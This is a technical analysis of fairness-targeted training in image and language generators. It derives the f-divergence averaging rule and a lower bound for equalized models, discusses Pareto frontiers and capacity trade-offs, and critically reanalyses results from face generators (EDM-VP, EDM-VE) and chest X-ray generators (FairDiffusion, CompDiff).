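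The task in training also differs from the task in use. In training, a diffusion model starts from a real image with noise added, and a language model continues real text. When they generate, both work from their own earlier output. A small early error can then lead to inputs that were rare in training, and this may happen more often for one group than for another even when both have the same loss.

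Vérine and colleagues found such a mismatch in their face generators. In one pretrained model, the losses for men and women differed at many noise levels. Conditional training almost eliminated this difference, but the gap in recall grew from 4.2 to 6.8 points, while the gap in FID shrank from 0.34 to 0.08. A second pretrained model had fairly balanced losses from the start, but its recall gap was 4.4 points, about the same as the first model's original gap. Min-max training left more of the loss difference than conditional training did, but reduced the first model's recall gap to 0.2 points. Equal losses alone can't explain that reduction, and Vérine and colleagues do not establish what else was responsible.

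The choice of which version of a model to keep can also make the outcome differ from the training objective. Developers save many versions during training, and even if every step focused on the worst group, they may keep the version that is best on average. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their main experiments, kept the version with the lowest overall FID among those that rendered age, sex and race accurately enough. Michel and colleagues kept the version with the lowest average loss over all languages, even for their min-max runs.

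## When must equal quality cost overall quality?

Choosing among saved versions of a model helps only if one of them is good. A generator's architecture and size limit how well it can serve each group, and no choice of training weights can remove that limit. If one group is harder to model than the others, making quality equal means lowering it for the other groups without improving it for the harder one. If the groups compete for limited capacity, making quality equal also lowers overall quality, but it improves quality for the worst-served group. A model that has not reached these limits can improve for every group at once.

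### Why the overall divergence is an average

The argument rests on the averaging rule for f-divergences, which takes only a few steps to derive. Every image or text belongs to exactly one group, so the integral that defines the divergence splits into one piece per group. Within group $a$ the densities are $p=\pi_a p_a$ and $q=\pi_a q_a$, with the same share $\pi_a$ in both because the generator's shares match the data's. The shares cancel inside $f$, and one factor of $\pi_a$ remains outside:

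$$\int_{\text{group } a} f\!\left(\frac{\pi_a p_a(x)}{\pi_a q_a(x)}\right)\pi_a q_a(x)\,dx = \pi_a \int f\!\left(\frac{p_a(x)}{q_a(x)}\right) q_a(x)\,dx$$

The extra charge for real data that the generator never produces splits in the same way. Adding up the groups gives

$$D_f(P\|Q)=\sum_a \pi_a\, D_f(P_a\|Q_a).$$

If the shares do not match, nothing cancels. For the KL divergence the damage is easy to separate, because the wrong shares simply add a term:

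$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_a \pi_a^P\log\frac{\pi_a^P}{\pi_a^Q}+\sum_a \pi_a^P\, D_{KL}(P_a\|Q_a)$$

When the data is split 80/20 and the output 90/10, the added term is about 0.044, regardless of image quality. Other f-divergences do not generally separate in this way.

### A lower bound for equalized models

In a family of candidate models that all have the right group shares, let $m_a$ be the lowest divergence that any model reaches for group $a$. Different groups may reach their lowest values in different models, so Vérine and colleagues define an idealised model, $Q^*$, that combines each group's best version from anywhere in the family. The overall divergence is a weighted average of the group divergences, so the best combination minimises each group's divergence separately, which gives $D_f(P_a\|Q^*_a)=m_a$.

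Their theorem concerns any model in the family whose group divergences differ by at most $\delta$:

$$D_f(P\|Q)\;\ge\;\max_a m_a-\delta$$

They prove it by contradiction, but a direct proof is shorter.

1. Call the hardest group $h$, the one with the largest $m_a$. Every model in the family has a divergence of at least $m_h$ on it.
2. The permitted gap is $\delta$, so every other group has a divergence of at least $m_h-\delta$.
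3. The overall divergence is an average of numbers that are all at least $m_h-\delta$, so it is at least $m_h-\delta$ too.

The direct proof also gives a slightly stronger result. Group $h$ itself never goes below $m_h$, so the overall divergence is at least $m_h-(1-\pi_h)\delta$.

Suppose the majority has a share of 0.8 and a best attainable divergence of 0.1, and the minority has a share of 0.2 and a best attainable divergence of 0.4. Suppose also that one model can reach both divergences, and that developers can worsen the majority's images by any amount without affecting the minority's. The best model for each permitted gap is then as follows.

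| Permitted gap $\delta$ | Majority | Minority | Overall | Theorem's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or no limit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 or lower |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Exact equality only levels down here, because it makes the overall divergence two and a half times as large while the minority's divergence stays at 0.4 in every row.

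With two groups, exact equality raises the overall divergence by the easier group's share times the difference between the groups' best attainable divergences, here $0.8\times0.3=0.24$. The increase is therefore largest when the hard group, here the minority, is small. Equality would raise the overall divergence from 0.103 to 0.4 if the hard group had a 1% share, but only from 0.34 to 0.4 if it had an 80% share.

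A sufficiently flexible family of models could in principle reach a divergence of 0 for every group, and equal quality would then require no loss of overall quality. The values 0.1 and 0.4 describe what one family can do, so a developer who finds a better architecture for the minority reduces both the minority's divergence and the loss of overall quality that equality requires.

### Equality and helping the worst group are different aims

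Min-max training aims to minimize the worst group's divergence, which does not require the sacrifice in the table. No model gets the minority's divergence below 0.4, and the model with divergences of 0.1 and 0.4 already reaches that minimum. But the model with 0.4 for both groups reaches it too, and min-max training does not favor either model, just as in the toy problem with the outlier.

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, pointed out this weakness for principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by projecting it onto a few dimensions shared by everyone. In their example, one group lies exactly along a line, while the other is equally hard to compress in every direction. A min-max objective may then choose a direction that gives the first group a large error without reducing the second group's error.

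The usual remedy is to consider only models on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no available model is a Pareto improvement on it. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, choose the frontier model with the smallest worst-group error. In the example above, that is the model with errors of 0.1 and 0.4. It is the only model on the frontier, because each group's error can vary independently. The set of achievable errors is then a rectangle, and *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) points out that the frontier in that case is a single point.

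Martinez and colleagues also prove that no model with equal errors is better for any group than their chosen min-max model. If every group has error $r$ in an equal-error model, the largest error in the min-max model is by definition at most $r$. If a frontier model has equal errors, it is also a min-max model. If none does, moving from the min-max model to equal errors hurts the better-served groups without helping any other group.

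Equalizing errors can hurt every group if it isn't done carefully. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) compares min-max training with an equal-error method on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, with groups defined by both race and gender. Under min-max training, the largest group error was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. The equal-error method gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39, higher than any group's error under min-max training. If the model could be degraded for chosen groups separately, raising every group's error to 0.325 would also have produced equality, with a much smaller loss of overall quality.

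Sometimes quality can be made equal only by lowering overall quality. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) give an example in *Algorithm Design*, in which a program predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a yes-or-no score. Following the score is the best rule for both groups, with an error rate of 1/4 for one and 1/3 for the other. If the program isn't given each person's group, the only way to equalize the error rates is to predict no better than a coin toss, which raises both to 1/2. If it is given the group, it can add mistakes for the better-served group alone, until both error rates are 1/3.

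Liang and colleagues give a general test for when equality is this wasteful. A problem is "group-balanced" if each group has a lower error than the other under the model that is best for it. Equality can then be reached without leaving the Pareto frontier. Otherwise the problem is "group-skewed", and closing the gap requires a model that is worse for at least one group and better for neither, except in an edge case where the best models already have equal errors. In the table above, the minority has the higher divergence even under its own best model, so the problem is skewed. Their results concern prediction, but this geometric part of the argument uses only the set of achievable group errors, so it should apply to generators if that set has a similar shape.

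### When groups compete for capacity

The theorem's idealised model gives every group its best version at once. In a real generator, the capacity spent on one group may be unavailable to another. Suppose a model devotes a fraction $s$ of its capacity to the majority and the rest to the minority, with divergences

$$D_A=\frac{0.1}{s},\qquad D_B=\frac{0.1}{1-s}.$$

The two groups are now equally hard, and only their shares differ, again 0.8 and 0.2. Eliminating $s$ gives the frontier, $1/D_A+1/D_B=10$. On a graph with the majority's divergence along the bottom and the minority's up the side, it is a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. These are some points on it:

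| Capacity for the majority | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 67% (lowest average) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.183 |
| 50% (equality) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.233 |

Moving from the lowest average to equality raises the overall divergence from 0.18 to 0.20. The majority's divergence rises by 0.05 and the minority's falls by 0.10. This is a trade between groups, and min-max training has the same solution as exact equality. The theorem is of little use here. Each group could reach 0.1 if it had the whole model, so the theorem guarantees only that an equalized model has an overall divergence of at least 0.1, half the true value of 0.20.

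Going from 67% to 60% gives the minority half of its total gain but adds only a sixth of the total increase in overall error. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes this kind of trade-off with a marginal price, the increase in overall error needed for a small further improvement in the worst group. It measures each group's error relative to the best that group could have had. In the capacity example, the marginal price is 0 at the lowest average error, about 0.16 at 60%, and 0.6 at equality. A developer who cares mostly about overall quality but a little about the minority should therefore move some way toward equality, though not necessarily all the way.

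Reweighting the groups is one way to move along the frontier. Martinez and colleagues show that, under convexity assumptions, every point on the frontier minimizes some weighted sum of the group errors. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses the same method to trace the frontier for group-balanced problems. In the capacity example, equal weights give equal divergences only because the two groups are equally hard.

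Experiments on machine translation suggest that splitting capacity like this is a reasonable first approximation. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues trained over 200 models with ample data for every language, so that model size was the main limit. For translation out of English, a model of size $N$ that drew a fraction $p$ of its training examples from one language did about as well on that language as a model of size $pN$ trained on that language alone. A fitted formula also closely predicted the measured frontier between German and Chinese quality across model sizes.

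The approximation fails for small weights. With 5% of the training examples, German received more than three times the predicted capacity. In translation into English, a language with a 5% weight received more than six times the predicted capacity. So languages share some capacity, and the example above exaggerates the conflict, especially for small groups. Surprisingly, German did no better alongside French than alongside Chinese, although French is more closely related to it.

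Language models provide similar evidence. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024), a study of more than 100 models, reports that the loss on a language family depends only on that family's share of the training data. If so, adding data from other families hurts a family only by reducing its share. This is at best approximately true, because *ATLAS* (2025) found that training on English often helps other languages.

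### What a larger model changes

If the capacity in the example doubles, every divergence halves. The lowest average becomes 0.09 and equality gives 0.10, so equality raises the average divergence by 0.01 instead of 0.02. The increase is still 11% of the lowest average. But a developer who can train the larger model can equalize the groups and still improve quality for both, because each group's divergence is then 0.10, compared with 0.15 and 0.30 in the smaller model.

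Real models improve more slowly. Fernandes and colleagues found that the part of the loss that a larger model can remove shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, and that $\alpha$ hardly depends on the training mixture. Doubling the model size halves this part only if $\alpha=1$. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, doubling the size would leave 81% of it, and cutting it in half would take a model about ten times as large. *ATLAS* found that larger models reduced the penalty for adding languages more effectively than more training tokens did, so more data is not a full substitute for a larger model.

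The remaining part of the loss, such as the entropy of a group's texts, does not shrink with model size at all, and it can differ between groups. To see the effect, add the limits of 0.1 and 0.4 from the first example to the capacity model, so that with capacity $C$

$$D_A=0.1+\frac{0.1}{Cs},\qquad D_B=0.4+\frac{0.1}{C(1-s)}.$$

The table below includes a third aim, minimax regret, alongside the lowest average and the min-max solution. A group's regret is how much worse it does than it would if the whole model served only that group. Minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible.

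| Capacity | Aim | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest average | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 1 | Minimax regret | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | Min-max (also equality) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | Lowest average | 0.115 | 0.43 | 0.178 |
| 10 | Minimax regret | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 10 | Min-max (also equality) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Here, as capacity grows, the overall quality lost to equality rises from 0.19 to 0.23, while the minority's gain from equality falls from 0.17 to 0.02. A larger model reduces competition between the groups, but the hard group remains harder than the other.

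In theory, min-max training never has to make one group worse without helping another, but the benefit may be very small. In the table, at a capacity of 10, it more than triples the majority's divergence and lowers the minority's by only 0.02. A developer could avoid this by stopping earlier on the frontier or by using regret.

Samadi and colleagues used regret for PCA and proved that with two groups, the solution gives both the same regret. Their algorithm is efficient, but its projection may need one extra dimension to match the optimum. This is the "one extra dimension" in their title, and it does not restore what the better-served group lost. The weakness of regret is that it takes each group's best attainable result as given. If that result is poor because developers collected little data or chose an architecture that suits other groups, regret does not count the shortfall.

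### Where the theorem stops

The theorem applies only when the shares match, the groups do not overlap and quality is measured with an f-divergence. In principle, overlapping groups such as women and people over 60 are easy to replace with separate groups for each combination of gender and age. Exact precision and recall can be written as f-divergences, so the theorem covers them. It does not cover their nearest-neighbour estimates, which can break the averaging rule.

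The theorem is false for FID, which is not an f-divergence. For example, the generator that swaps men's and women's backgrounds has an FID of 4 for each group and 0 overall. If it were the only model in the family, the gap would be zero and the best attainable FID would be 4 for both groups, so an FID version of the theorem would imply an overall FID of at least 4 rather than the actual 0.

Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, prove a relation that does hold for FID. The overall score is at most the average of the class FIDs plus a term for how far the class averages are from the right places. This is an upper bound. It guarantees a good overall FID when both parts are good, but poor class FIDs do not force the overall FID to be poor. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, two generators had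 overall FIDs of 4.31 and 4.46, on a scale adjusted for the number of features. Their average class FIDs were 7.14 and 17.07. (The second generator often drew the wrong class.)

Vérine and colleagues leave open whether similar theorems hold for FID. Until someone proves one, a change in overall FID after fairness-targeted training is not evidence for or against the theorem. A frontier is still useful because it requires only a score for each group, but overall FID does not necessarily improve or worsen with the groups' scores along it.

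### Models that have not reached the frontier

The losses in overall quality described so far apply to models that are already as good as their model family allows. Most real models probably still have room to improve, because training stopped early, the optimizer found a mediocre solution, or the architecture wastes capacity. For such models, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) goes too far in stating that enforcing fairness constraints "inevitably harms model performance".

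In the capacity example, with the original capacity of 1 and no added limits, a half-trained model might have divergences of 0.22 for the majority and 0.40 for the minority, or 0.256 overall. Fairness-targeted training could bring both groups to 0.20, which closes the gap and lowers the overall divergence by 0.056. But the same amount of ordinary training might have reached the lowest average, 0.18. The fairness-trained model would then be 0.02 worse overall, a loss that a comparison with the starting model does not show.

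A better design can help every group. CompDiff, a medical image generator by Ibrahim and colleagues, had the lowest FID in 28 of 29 comparisons with earlier systems, counting overall, equity-scaled and subgroup scores. This suggests that the earlier systems could have been improved for nearly every group.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* proposes adding a no-harm condition to equality. If that means no group may end up worse off than before, a developer can satisfy it starting from the half-trained model but not from the model with the lowest average, where any gain for the minority makes results worse for the majority. Whether a method meets the condition can therefore depend on how good the original model was. To measure how much equality itself lowers quality, an experiment needs a second model that starts from the same point and gets the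 same amount of further training with the ordinary objective.

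## What happened when face generators were trained for equal quality?

Min-max training nearly equalized the scores for men and women in two face generators, but in one of them it made both groups' scores worse. Vérine and colleagues ran the experiment to test their requirement of equal quality, and describe the result as a redistribution of errors across groups. That description fits their numbers poorly, because on most measures both groups' scores moved in the same direction.

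### The set-up

The starting points were two public diffusion models, EDM-VP and EDM-VE, that generate 64×64-pixel images of faces. Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained both on FFHQ and describe the training in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). The names come from two older schemes for adding noise, "variance preserving" and "variance exploding", but the final versions differ only in network architecture.

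Vérine and colleagues compared four versions of each model: the pretrained one as downloaded, and one each from conditional training, reweighting and min-max training.

Generated faces come without gender labels, so the researchers labeled them with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, after fine-tuning it on FFHQ's gender-labeled photographs. They used features from the same network to compute precision and recall. Each group's scores came from 20,000 generated images and 20,000 real ones. In the tables below, each gender's share of the generated images matches its share of the data. When a model could not take gender as an input, the researchers reached those shares by discarding surplus images.

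They estimated precision and recall with the method from *TopP&R* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023), which identifies the regions where images are dense and ignores sparse outliers. Their main fairness measure was the gap in the sum of precision and recall, where a perfect sum is 200.

### Results for the VP model

| VP model | Men, precision + recall | Women, precision + recall | Gap | FID, men / women | Overall FID |
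|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 95.2 + 91.7 = 186.9 | 97.2 + 87.5 = 184.7 | 2.2 | 3.12 / 2.78 | 2.33 |
| Conditional | 96.8 + 91.5 = 188.3 | 98.4 + 84.7 = 183.1 | 5.2 | 3.41 / 3.32 | 2.75 |
| Reweighted | 94.9 + 92.2 = 187.1 | 96.7 + 89.8 = 186.5 | 0.6 | 3.28 / 2.84 | 2.44 |
| Min-max | 96.8 + 86.6 = 183.4 | 96.7 + 86.4 = 183.1 | 0.3 | 3.51 / 3.27 | 2.75 |

Min-max training cut the gap between men and women in the sum of precision and recall from 2.2 points to 0.3, but the sum fell by 3.5 points for men and 1.6 for women. Men's recall dropped from 91.7 to 86.6, and women's, which was already lower, dropped from 87.5 to 86.4. FID worsened for both groups and overall. All three measures therefore show levelling down. Only precision shows a trade between the groups, with men, who started lower, gaining 1.6 points and women losing 0.5.

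Women were the worst group by the sum in all four versions. Min-max training, which is meant to help the worst group, left their sum at 183.1, lower than before and level with conditional training.

With reweighting, the sum for women was 186.5, the best worst-group result in the table, and the gap between the groups' sums nearly closed. Both groups' sums were higher than in the pretrained model, but FID worsened slightly for both and the FID gap widened. The reweighted model had a higher sum and a lower FID for each group than the min-max model, so the sums could be made nearly equal without the losses that came with min-max training.

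Conditional training raised the sum by 1.4 points for men and lowered it by 1.6 for women, which widened the gap between them to the largest of the four methods. Its FID gap was the smallest of the four, but only because FID worsened more for women (up 0.54) than for men (up 0.29).

The sum of precision and recall also understates how unequal the pretrained model was. Men trailed by 2.0 points in precision but led by 4.2 in recall, so the sum shows a gap of only 2.2. It also gives a point of realism (precision) the same weight as a point of variety (recall), which might not suit a user who needs varied faces.

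### Were the errors redistributed?

Vérine and colleagues caution that their fairness gains are "a redistribution of errors across groups" and do not improve results for everyone, and they cite the fall in men's recall as the drawback. But errors are redistributed only if some group ends up with fewer of them. In the VP model, min-max training worsened precision, recall and FID for women, who already had the lower recall and the lower sum. Men gained only in precision.

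The VE model gives a different picture:

| VE model | Men, precision + recall | Women, precision + recall | Gap | FID, men / women | Overall FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 95.9 + 87.8 = 183.7 | 98.0 + 83.4 = 181.4 | 2.3 | 3.27 / 2.92 | 2.49 |
| Conditional | 98.2 + 87.1 = 185.3 | 97.4 + 84.4 = 181.8 | 3.5 | 3.54 / 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Reweighted | 94.6 + 90.2 = 184.8 | 95.3 + 87.2 = 182.5 | 2.3 | 3.22 / 3.17 | 2.55 |
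| Min-max | 96.9 + 89.5 = 186.4 | 97.2 + 88.4 = 185.6 | 0.8 | 3.67 / 3.34 | 2.81 |

(The researchers give 2.2 for the reweighted gap, presumably from unrounded scores.)

Here min-max training raised the sum by 2.7 points for men and 4.2 for women, a Pareto improvement on that measure that also cut the gap by about two thirds. But FID worsened by 0.40 for men and 0.42 for women, and the FID gap barely changed.

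FID can disagree with precision and recall because it depends more on how often a generator produces each kind of face. If min-max training made the model generate unusual faces more often than they occur in the photographs, recall could rise while FID got worse. The disagreement could also arise because the measures use different networks, DINOv2 for precision and recall and Inception for FID. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

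Min-max training worsened FID for both groups in both models, and each time its worst-group FID was the highest of the four methods. Its effect on the sum of precision and recall changed sign between the two models, which differ only in architecture. The evidence that min-max training worsened FID for both groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped or harmed precision and recall.

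Vérine and colleagues also scored every method with equal numbers of men and women and found the same pattern. Min-max training lowered the sum in VP by 3.9 points for men and 2.2 for women, raised it in VE by 2.9 and 5.0, and worsened every group's FID. These scores appear to come from the same trained models, so they are not a replication.

The clearest shift in quality between groups in the two tables came from conditional training in VP, which lowered quality for the worse-served group and raised it for the better-served one.

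In their lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Vérine and colleagues write that their approach keeps overall performance "competitive". The overall FID rose by 18% in VP and 13% in VE. Whether results with that increase are competitive depends on the use, and a viewer might not notice the difference. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of randomness in FID scores, points out that FID can change because of differences too small to perceive.

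### What the pretrained baseline can't show

All of these changes are relative to models that received no further training. Vérine and colleagues do not report results for a model that continued training with the ordinary loss for as long as the others, which would isolate the effect of the min-max rule.

There is reason to expect further training alone to worsen FID. Karras and colleagues saved a snapshot of each model every 2.5 million training images, up to 200 million, and reported the one with the lowest FID. If the public files are those snapshots, the baseline was selected from about 80 for its low FID, and a model trained further in the ordinary way would probably score slightly worse.

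A lack of augmentation is another possible cause of the FID increase. Karras and colleagues found that randomly flipping, rotating and stretching the training images improved FID from 2.60 to 2.39 for VP and from 2.81 to 2.53 for VE. Vérine and colleagues do not mention augmentation in their training details. Leaving it out could in principle produce half of the FID increase in VP and most of it in VE.

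The amount of further training is also unclear. Vérine and colleagues report 1 million steps of 256 images each, or 256 million images, which is more than the original training used. They also report that training took roughly five hours on eight V100 graphics processors. Karras and colleagues needed about four days for 200 million images, also on eight V100s. At that speed, five hours would cover only about 10 million images.

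The reweighted models provide a partial check on these results. Because the data were 44% men and 56% women, giving the two groups equal influence required weights of only 1.14 for men and 0.89 for women. The researchers also adjusted the weights by noise level, but reweighting was probably close to ordinary further training. It raised overall FID by 0.11 in VP and 0.06 in VE, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for min-max training.

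If both methods used the same settings, as the description suggests, then snapshot selection, augmentation and extra training explain only a small part of the min-max increase. The rest would come from the min-max rule itself or from chance differences between runs. The rule may contribute because it leaves out the better-served group's images at each noise level, so each update uses fewer images and is noisier.

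VP and VE still conflict when the reweighted model is the baseline. Compared with that model, the min-max sums in VP are 3.7 points lower for men and 3.4 points lower for women, while those in VE are 1.6 points higher for men and 3.1 points higher for women.

### How far the scores move by chance

Vérine and colleagues averaged precision and recall over ten calculations that differed only in the random projection used to reduce the features' dimensionality before scoring. They do not report how much the scores vary across training runs.

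Their results contain an accidental check on measurement noise, because they scored each pretrained model both at matched shares and at equal shares. Changing the proportion of men does not change what the generated men look like, so each group should score the same both times. In VP, each group's precision and recall differ by at most 0.6 points between the two measurements. In VE, men's precision was 95.9 in one measurement and 97.2 in the other, and their recall was 87.8 and 85.8. The precision gap between men and women was 2.1 points in the first and 0.4 in the second.

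The sums were steadier but still differed by up to 0.7 points, so the difference between a gap of 0.3 under min-max training and 0.6 under reweighting is meaningless. The men's loss of 3.5 points in VP and the women's gain of 4.2 in VE are probably too large to be measurement noise. The women's loss of 1.6 in VP is less certain, although the second measurement also shows a loss.

Karras and colleagues put random variation in FID at about ±2% with 50,000 generated images. The group scores used fewer images and may vary more; men's FID in the pretrained VP model was 3.12 in one measurement and 2.99 in the other, a difference of about 4%. Min-max training raised FID by much more than either amount, by 12% to 18% for each group and overall.

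None of these checks measures variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method can produce different models because the starting weights, the order of the images or the noise differ. *The FID Lottery* describes how to measure this variation by training several models with different random seeds and generating several sets of images from each. Without such runs, readers can't tell whether VP and VE respond differently to min-max training or whether another run of VP would have given results like VE's.

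The missing runs would take the same eight processors only a little over eight days. That covers five runs of each of the three trained methods and of an ordinary continuation, for both architectures, at five hours per run.

### An overall precision below that of both groups

After min-max training, the VP model had an overall precision of 89.4, even though precision was 96.8 for men and 96.7 for women. Like the overall recall of the deliberately damaged images, this score is outside the range that the exact definition allows. Recall has the opposite problem, since overall recall rose from 84.3 to 91.2 while recall fell for each group.

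The estimator of Kim and colleagues allows such results. It smooths the real features into a density estimate $\hat p$ and the generated features into another, $\hat q$. By resampling each set, it works out how far each estimate could be off by chance, which gives the thresholds $c_{\text{real}}$ and $c_{\text{gen}}$. It then counts only the places where the density is above the threshold. For generated images $y_1,\dots,y_m$,

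$$\text{precision}=\frac{\#\{j:\ \hat p(y_j)>c_{\text{real}}\ \text{and}\ \hat q(y_j)>c_{\text{gen}}\}}{\#\{j:\ \hat q(y_j)>c_{\text{gen}}\}}.$$

Pooling the groups changes both the densities and the thresholds. Suppose a generated face lies where the density of real men is 0.010. If the threshold for men alone is 0.008, the face counts as realistic. Adding an equal number of real women, none of whom look like this face, halves the density there to 0.005. The threshold also falls because there are more images, but it may not halve. If it falls only to 0.006, the same face counts as unrealistic, provided it still clears the threshold for generated images.

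This explains how the overall score can fall below both group scores, but not why the shortfall is so large after min-max training and much smaller or absent in the pretrained models. In VE, overall precision also fell, from 97.9 to 89.2. The shortfall of over seven points in VP is larger than any gap in the sum of precision and recall in either table. The overall sum in VP rose slightly, from 179.5 to 180.6, while the sums for men and women both fell. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to whether min-max training made the generator better or worse.

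### Two large groups and one attribute

The experiment covers one attribute with two values, and the two groups are similar in size. Women had the lower recall even though they make up most of FFHQ, so a shortage of women in the data can't explain the original gap. That gap was also small, which left min-max training little to correct. A group that made up 1% of the data would be a much harder test, because most batches of 256 images would contain only a few of its members.

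Scores for two broad groups can also hide changes within each group. The loss of recall for women in VP might be spread evenly, or it might fall mainly on older women or women with darker skin, and scores for women as a whole don't show which.

The network that labels a generated face as male or female also supplies the features used to measure how realistic the face is. It assigns even ambiguous faces to one of the two groups, so if a training method produces more of them, the scores for men and women could change even if the clearly male and clearly female faces stayed the same. Human labels for a sample of the generated faces would show how often this happens.

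## Does the same cost appear in other image generators?

The face experiment compared two large groups. Medical image collections contain much smaller groups, and object image collections can have classes with only a few pictures. Researchers have tried several kinds of fairness-targeted training on both. Methods that only reweight or resample the data had mixed effects on quality. Changing how the generator represents groups often improved both the overall score and most group scores. However, few of the experiments both compared the method with ordinary training on equal terms and reported a score for every group.

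### Chest X-rays and eye scans

Luo and colleagues, who developed FairDiffusion's adaptive loss weighting, first tested ordinary Stable Diffusion on medical images. They found significant differences in quality across gender, race and ethnicity, and report that their method made quality more equal on eye scans, skin images and chest X-rays.

A later comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues is better suited to detecting a loss of quality than the face experiment, which had no control for adaptive reweighting. They trained FairDiffusion, their own CompDiff, and RoentGen-v2, an X-ray generator whose text prompts include the patient's age, sex and race. All three models started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had the same training budget, and each was trained three times. FairDiffusion differs from RoentGen-v2 only in its loss weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adaptive reweighting.

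| | RoentGen-v2 | FairDiffusion | CompDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, FID | 88.4 ± 4.7 | 85.6 ± 1.7 | 74.7 ± 5.7 |
| Chest X-rays, radiology FID | 8.62 | 8.85 | 6.64 |
| Chest X-rays, precision | 0.329 | 0.344 | 0.396 |
| Chest X-rays, recall | 0.480 | 0.234 | 0.387 |
| Chest X-rays, coverage | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.139 |
| Eye scans, FID | 72.7 ± 3.7 | 64.2 ± 1.8 | 60.1 ± 4.3 |

(The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs. Radiology FID replaces Inception with a network trained on medical scans, and its scale is different.)

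On chest X-rays, reweighting lowered FID by 2.8 points and raised radiology FID by 0.23. The first change is smaller than the standard deviation among the RoentGen-v2 runs, and neither is good evidence of a gain or a loss. On eye scans, FID fell by 8.5 points, a clearer gain. Judged by FID, FairDiffusion did not cause the loss of overall quality that min-max training caused on faces.

Recall is the exception and fell by half. Coverage, which also measures variety, rose slightly, so the fall in recall may not mean a severe loss of variety. Coverage is the share of real images whose spheres contain at least one generated image. Recall uses spheres around the generated images instead, so a few outliers get very large spheres and can seem to cover many real images. Such outliers may account for some of RoentGen-v2's high recall.

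Radiologists' ratings fit that explanation. Two radiologists scored images for realism from 1 to 5 without knowing which generator had made them. RoentGen-v2 averaged 2.36, FairDiffusion 4.13, CompDiff 4.17 and real X-rays 4.92. However, the generated images came from only two models per method, which were separate from those in the main experiment and trained without certain groups of patients, so the ratings are not conclusive about what happened to recall in that experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues call recall "unstable" and include it only for completeness.

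Reweighting did not clearly improve classifiers trained on the generated X-rays either. Their average score for detecting disease, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.68 with FairDiffusion's images and 0.69 with RoentGen-v2's. They labelled diseased patients healthy 44% of the time with FairDiffusion's images and 46% with RoentGen-v2's. CompDiff's images gave better results on both measures, at 0.72 and 40%.

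### Better scores for every group, but the same spread

CompDiff improved quality in all but one of the 29 group comparisons. The exception was eye scans of Black patients, where FairDiffusion's FID was 1.1 points lower. CompDiff also had the lowest equity-scaled FID for combinations of age, sex and race on chest X-rays, at 12.1, compared with 14.3 for FairDiffusion and 14.2 for RoentGen-v2. This score adds the overall FID to the average distance between the overall FID and each group's FID, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that quality is more equal across groups.

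Subtracting the overall radiology FID from each model's equity score leaves only the part that measures differences between groups. That part is about 5.5 for CompDiff, 5.5 for FairDiffusion and 5.6 for RoentGen-v2. CompDiff's better equity score therefore comes almost entirely from better overall quality, as if two groups' FIDs had fallen from 4 and 8 to 2 and 6, with the same gap between them. FairDiffusion was designed to reduce these differences but hardly changed them. FID comes out higher for groups with few images, so some of the 5.5 is an artefact that no training method could remove.

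Among the 16 combinations with at least 20 test images, CompDiff's radiology FID was 14.9% lower than RoentGen-v2's and 18.1% lower than FairDiffusion's. These figures imply that FairDiffusion did about 4% worse than RoentGen-v2 on those combinations. The researchers could not tell the methods apart on combinations with fewer images.

FairDiffusion did better in a second experiment, where Ibrahim and colleagues removed eight combinations from the training data and asked the generators to produce them anyway. They ran it once with the eight rarest combinations and once with the next eight rarest.

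| Average radiology FID | RoentGen-v2 | FairDiffusion | CompDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rarest combinations | 12.5 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Next eight | 9.4 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

FairDiffusion beat RoentGen-v2 on 12 of the 16 missing combinations. Reweighting can't raise the weight of a group that has no images, so any benefit must have come indirectly. Perhaps the model learned more from the remaining rare groups, which share an age, sex or race with the missing ones. The researchers chose which saved version to keep by its score on the missing combinations, whereas in the main experiment they chose by overall FID. Reweighting may help rare groups only if the saved version is also chosen by its score on those groups. With Inception features, however, FairDiffusion did better on only 9 of the 16, and its average advantage was under one point on scores that ranged from 119 to 244.

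CompDiff may have a drawback of its own, which is weaker control over the output. A classifier recognised the requested race in 94.9% of CompDiff's chest X-rays, compared with 97.4% and 98.0% for the other two generators. CompDiff's error in the patient's apparent age was 8.7 years, compared with 6.5 and 8.0 for the others. With three runs per method, these differences could be due to chance.

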